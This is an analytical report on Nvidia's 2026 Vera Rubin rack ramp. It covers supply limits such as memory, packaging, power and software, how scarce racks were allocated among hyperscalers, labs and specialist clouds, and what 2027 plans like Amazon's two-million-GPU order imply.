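Nvidia calls this the fastest product ramp in its history, and by revenue it may well be. But Rubin costs more per gigawatt than Blackwell, so record revenue doesn't prove that clouds installed racks or added computing sites at a record rate. Kress put Blackwell revenue at $25 billion per gigawatt, so Blackwell hardware for the same half gigawatt would have brought in only $12.5 billion.

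### What limited the number of racks?

Nvidia had more orders than it could fill. In August, Kress forecast revenue growth of about 70% for fiscal 2028, which roughly matches calendar 2027, and called this a "supply-constrained outlook". Customers' forecasts pointed to growth of 100%. Demand would then be twice the current year's revenue and supply about 1.7 times, leaving about 15% of demand unmet.

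When an analyst asked Huang to rank the constraints, he declined, saying that "our entire supply chain is challenged" and that everybody was working at full speed. The evidence is therefore stronger for some limits than for others.

Vera Rubin racks seem to have been scarcer than powered buildings in 2026. Nvidia expected specialist AI clouds to end the year with 8 gigawatts of installed capacity, up from about 3 at the end of 2025. The first quarter of Vera Rubin sales to all customers would fill only a tenth of the added 5 gigawatts, so most of the new capacity must have gone to older hardware, even if the next quarter's sales were much higher.

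#### Memory and chip packaging

Memory is the best-documented shortage. In August, Kress described "extreme pricing conditions" and said memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would go higher in 2027. She blamed the AI build-out for much of the scarcity. Nvidia forecast that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, would fall from 75% to between 71% and 72% in the quarter ending in January. It also raised its own prices starting the following quarter, so cloud providers will pay part of the added cost.

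High prices show that memory was scarce, but they don't prove that the shortage delayed any racks. Nvidia had prepared by building up $32 billion of inventory before the launch. Its margin in the October quarter was 74.9%, above the 74% it had forecast, so higher costs had not yet reduced it as much as Kress expected.

The shortage may also help explain why Nvidia lowered the rated speed of the rack's HBM4 in October. A lower speed could let suppliers deliver chips that would have failed at the higher one. Nvidia said the earlier numbers were preliminary targets. The two explanations could both be true, since Nvidia may have missed those targets because suppliers couldn't make enough chips that met them.

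Nvidia added suppliers of both substrates and advanced packaging, according to Eastmoney. Packaging is the step in which a factory mounts the processor and its memory stacks close together on a base called a substrate. Nvidia may have added the suppliers because its existing ones could not keep up, or to protect itself against a failure at one of them. The extra capacity helped Nvidia raise its growth forecast to 75% in November.

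#### Rack assembly

There is little sign that assembly held back the NVL72. In July, Nvidia said its supply chain included more than 350 factory sites in 30 countries, and the cable-free trays are much quicker to assemble than their predecessors.

The documented delay concerns Kyber, a later rack designed for Nvidia's next chip, Rubin Ultra. In July, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) covered a SemiAnalysis report that blamed problems with the midplane, a large circuit board that connects the parts of the rack. Nvidia had also dropped a stopgap design after customers objected.

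Nvidia replied that "our roadmap is intact", and Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin. Shilov noted in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (2026) that Huang did not address the reported Kyber delay. In November, Kress still expected Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027. The reported delay and Kress's forecast can both be true if Nvidia first sells Vera Rubin Ultra in its current type of rack. That would suit clouds that have just prepared their halls for the NVL72, because they could use them for longer.

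#### Halls that can take the racks

A Vera Rubin rack needs liquid cooling and a floor that can carry about 1.8 tonnes. ServerNews compared this with AMD's coming Helios racks, which will weigh close to 5 tonnes, so a hall built for AI may have to support heavier racks than the NVL72.

Cloud providers with modern sites could probably meet the physical requirements. A ServerNews headline described Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin as operating and ready for Vera Rubin. Owners of older, air-cooled halls had to choose between rebuilding them and waiting for a new site. No cloud provider covered here has publicly blamed floor strength or cooling for a late Vera Rubin service.

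#### Power and construction

Huang told investors that companies have to secure "land, power, and shell" two or three years ahead. A shell is a finished building without its computing equipment. On that schedule, a company opening a hall in late 2026 would have committed to it in 2023 or 2024, well before Nvidia launched Vera Rubin. A cloud provider that underestimated its needs could not add capacity in time for the first racks.

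Delays like the one at Nebius, where some capacity slipped into 2027, can involve large sums. At $40 billion per gigawatt, a 100-megawatt hall holds about $4 billion of Nvidia hardware. If the hall opens six months late, that hardware has nowhere to be installed or goes to a competitor.

Scarce power also makes the new rack more attractive. A cloud provider with a fixed electricity supply can increase its output by replacing old racks with ones that produce more tokens per megawatt, without waiting years for another grid connection.

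#### Software

Software delayed particular features more than the rollout as a whole. Labs with their own engineers could start in the summer, and Ineffable was testing its own programs in July. Customers that relied on ready-made software had to wait, since vLLM didn't announce support for the rack until months later. Azure's confidential computing for whole racks was still unfinished in November.

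### Who received the scarce racks?

Nvidia says it charges all customers the same prices and does not sell places in the queue. According to Eastmoney's account of the November call, Nvidia first considers whether a customer's site is ready and whether the money is in place. This makes commercial sense, because a rack in storage earns its buyer nothing and may delay the buyer's next order. It also means that buildings and power affected which customers received racks first, even while the supply of parts limited the total.

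The rule favours hyperscalers, which can pay for racks and buildings with income from their existing businesses, over AI labs and specialist clouds, which often need loans. Nvidia's revenue from hyperscalers grew 23% to $60 billion in the October quarter, which Kress attributed to Vera Rubin and continued strength in Grace Blackwell. In August, she had expected other customers to drive most of the quarter's growth, with hyperscalers picking up later as more Vera Rubin hardware became available. The hyperscalers evidently received or paid for their hardware sooner than she expected.

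The rest of Nvidia's data-centre business grew by 18% to $47 billion, mainly because of Vera Rubin deliveries to leading specialist clouds and because AI labs had begun building their own data centres. Nvidia did not report Vera Rubin revenue separately for the two groups, so their shares of the racks are unknown.

Nvidia can also help a customer pass the funding test. For some specialist clouds, it promises to pay for part of a site's capacity whether or not anyone uses it. Lenders can then count on the site earning a minimum income, and Nvidia takes a share of the cloud's revenue above it. For one unnamed AI lab, Nvidia agreed to support the credit behind nearly 2 gigawatts of computing. Its guarantees totalled $118 billion by November, according to Eastmoney. Because Nvidia chooses whose financing to support, the allocation isn't neutral even when prices are equal.

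Kress argued in August that the risk was limited because Nvidia could move the hardware to other customers if one failed to pay. That argument is convincing while all cloud providers' capacity is in use. In a general downturn, many customers could run short of money at once, and there would be fewer others to take their machines.

#### What could everyone else do?

Customers without a place in the queue had few good alternatives. In July, *Microsoft Taps AMD For At Scale AI CPU And GPU Clusters* (Morgan, 2026) reported that Nvidia and AMD had already sold every GPU they could make for the rest of the year. Nvidia said in November that rents for its older B300 chips had risen by more than 60% since their launch, and that some customers were renewing contracts for the much older Hopper GPUs at up to twice the original price.

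Microsoft ordered AMD's Helios racks as well as Nvidia's. Neither Microsoft nor AMD disclosed the size of the order, which Morgan estimated at hundreds of thousands of GPUs and $5 billion to $10 billion. A second supplier protects Microsoft against delays at Nvidia but not against the memory shortage. Each Helios rack holds 31 TB of HBM4, 50% more than an NVL72, so the two products compete for similar parts.

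### Plans for 2027

Nvidia expects supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of its fiscal 2028, in January 2028. By November, it had committed to $390 billion of purchases to increase supply. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, put its combined commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. Kress described the supply agreements as essential for the Vera Rubin ramp and the following year's products. These agreements reserve parts and factory capacity, so they are a better guide to what Nvidia can build than its customers' announcements are, but they don't guarantee that suppliers will deliver on time.

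AI labs will account for more of the demand. Nvidia expected leading labs to provide about 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2026, and expected roughly a quarter of its total business in 2027 to come from labs it supports financially. OpenAI alone had existing and planned commitments for about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia hardware through 2030, 24 times the half gigawatt of Vera Rubin hardware expected to be sold in its first quarter. Meta also planned to expand its use of Vera Rubin for its AI agents.

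#### Amazon's two million GPUs

Amazon's plan to add two million Nvidia GPUs is the largest cloud plan with stated dates. Kress's schedule runs from the quarter that ended in October 2026 to the one ending around July 2028. Buck gives 2027 and 2028, which mostly matches, and he may have left out a small first delivery.

If all two million were Rubin GPUs in NVL72 racks, they would fill about 27,800 racks, need 5 gigawatts at Nvidia's planning figure, and be worth about $200 billion at Kress's rate. Amazon's mix will differ because it also sells instances with eight GPUs and Nvidia plans to introduce Rubin Ultra in 2027. Kress said some of the Vera CPUs in the agreement would come integrated with Rubin, so at least part of the order is for Vera Rubin systems.

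If deliveries are spread evenly over Kress's eight quarters, Amazon alone will need 250,000 GPUs a quarter. That is more than Nvidia sold to all its customers in the first quarter of Rubin production, an estimated 150,000 to 200,000. Nvidia will have to increase output several times over to supply Amazon at that pace and fill orders from Microsoft, OpenAI and the specialist clouds. Amazon will also have to find several gigawatts of power in less than two years.
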